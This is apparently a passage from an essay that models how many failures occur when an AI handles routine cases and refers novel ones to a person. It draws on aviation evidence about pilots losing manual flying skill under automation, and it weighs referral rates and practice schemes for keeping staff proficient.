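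The share of novel cases may be the hardest number to estimate. The FAA working group reports that crews complete only one flight in ten as originally planned. In a survey presented by Holbrook, 75% of control tower staff said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that their written procedures didn't specify. If every departure from the plan counts as novel, the share is far above 2.6% and the AI in the example falls far short of human performance. But pilots have practised most of these changes many times, so few are novel in a way that matters for the task. If only failures without a checklist count, the share is probably well below 2.6%.

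Some people the working group interviewed worried that failures without a checklist were becoming more common, because aircraft systems now depend on each other in ways manufacturers can't fully test.

### Handing novel cases to a person

The AI doesn't have to handle every novel case itself. Suppose it recognizes 80% of them and passes those 160 cases to the human, who still fails on 25%. The total falls to about 66 failures, a third fewer than the human would have alone. But if the human has lost practice and now fails on 45% of novel cases, the total goes back up to about 98:

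| Arrangement | Routine cases | Novel cases the AI handles | Novel cases the human handles | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 49 | none | 50 | 99 |
| AI alone | 10 | 80 | none | 90 |
| AI passes on 80% of novel cases | 10 | 16 | 40 | 66 |
| The same, after the human has lost practice | 10 | 16 | 72 | 98 |

In the last row, the organization has almost as many failures as before it had the AI, and more than it would have if the AI handled every case. Handing a case to the human helps only if she is better at it than the AI, which in this example means she must fail on fewer than 40% of novel cases.

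The total of 66 assumes that the AI would have failed equally often on the novel cases it recognizes and the ones it misses, which may be too optimistic. If the 40 cases that the AI misses look routine, as the internists' harder cases may have, it might fail on all of them. The total would then be 10 + 40 + 40 = 90, so recognizing 80% of novel cases would be no better than the AI working alone. In the best case, the AI recognizes every novel case on which it would have failed, and the total is 50.

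Unnecessary referrals do much less damage. If the AI also referred 5% of routine cases, the human would handle 490 more cases, but the total number of failures would rise by only about two. An organization with enough staff should therefore prefer an AI that refers too many cases rather than too few, at least while people still review them carefully.

### How people lose skill when software takes the routine work

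The best-documented worry about lost practice comes from aviation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a US government audit, cites an FAA estimate that crews use automation for 90% of flight time. It reports that experts question whether pilots get enough training and experience to stay proficient at flying by hand. It adds that pilots used to automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or they have to take over.

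Airline policy can make this worse. Flight Safety Foundation quotes an audience member at an industry discussion who complained that airlines expect crews to use manual flying skills in any malfunction but normally require them to use automation from take-off. The co-pilots of Air France 447 were in this position when their autopilot disconnected.

There is limited evidence that pilots' skills have declined. The FAA working group interviewed airlines, manufacturers and a training organization. Almost all of them mentioned a possible decline, but few had direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on manual skills. The working group also found manual handling errors in over 60% of the 26 accident reports it reviewed. However, it had chosen accidents relevant to automated flight systems, and without a comparable figure from an earlier period, this figure can't show a decline.

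The working group cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls differently from pilots of less automated aircraft, particularly in abnormal situations. This is closer to the evidence we need, but a difference in how pilots move the controls isn't necessarily a difference in safety, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

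The observers' records of normal flights are consistent with the idea that pilots are less precise at manoeuvres they rarely perform, even when they have trained for them. When an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast, the crew can land anyway or go around, which means climbing away to try again. Crews landed from 97% of unstable approaches, and about nine in ten of those landings stayed within all limits. They went around in the other 3%, and in 98% of those cases they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Most of these errors had no serious consequences, and going around from an unstable approach may simply be harder than landing from one.

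Loss of practice can also make people less willing to take over. Some pilots told the working group that they lacked confidence in their own flying and were more comfortable letting the automation handle a situation. In roughly a quarter of the accidents the group reviewed, pilots were overconfident in the automation, and in some of these they were reluctant to intervene. In the invented example, the human might receive all 160 novel cases and simply accept the AI's answer to many of them.

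The aviation evidence makes some loss of skill plausible, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be, so it doesn't support a rise from 25% to 45% in particular. It also concerns autopilots, which take over a physical skill. Skill at diagnosing patients or reviewing contracts may fade faster or more slowly without practice.

The opposite could happen in some kinds of work. Suppose ten people used to share the 10,000 cases, so that each saw 20 novel ones a year. If a single specialist now handles the 160 that the AI passes on, she sees eight times as many novel cases as any of the ten did, and she may become better at them than they were. This could work for medical images or insurance claims, which an organization can send to one person from many places, but not for airliners, because each one needs somebody on board who is ready to act within seconds. This arrangement also depends on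 people who learned the routine work before the AI took it over, unless newcomers can learn to handle novel cases without first seeing many routine ones.

Where one specialist can't take all the novel cases, an organization can give people some of the routine work to keep them in practice. Suppose the human handles 20% of the routine cases, and this keeps her failure rate on novel cases at 25%. She makes about eight more errors on the routine cases than the AI would, but avoids 32 on the novel ones. The total is about 74 failures, compared with 98 if she does no routine work and loses her skill. If the practice doesn't help, the total is about 106, which is worse than having no AI.

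Whether practice helps probably depends on the kind of practice, as it did in the simulator experiment with engine and rudder failures. Trainers told the FAA working group that the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure the underlying skill. One airline had added a simulator session for all its pilots and changed its policy to encourage more hand-flying. To find out whether such measures work, an organization would have to give its staff unfamiliar cases without warning after they had worked with the AI for a year or two, because their failure rate from before they used the AI would no longer be a reliable guide.
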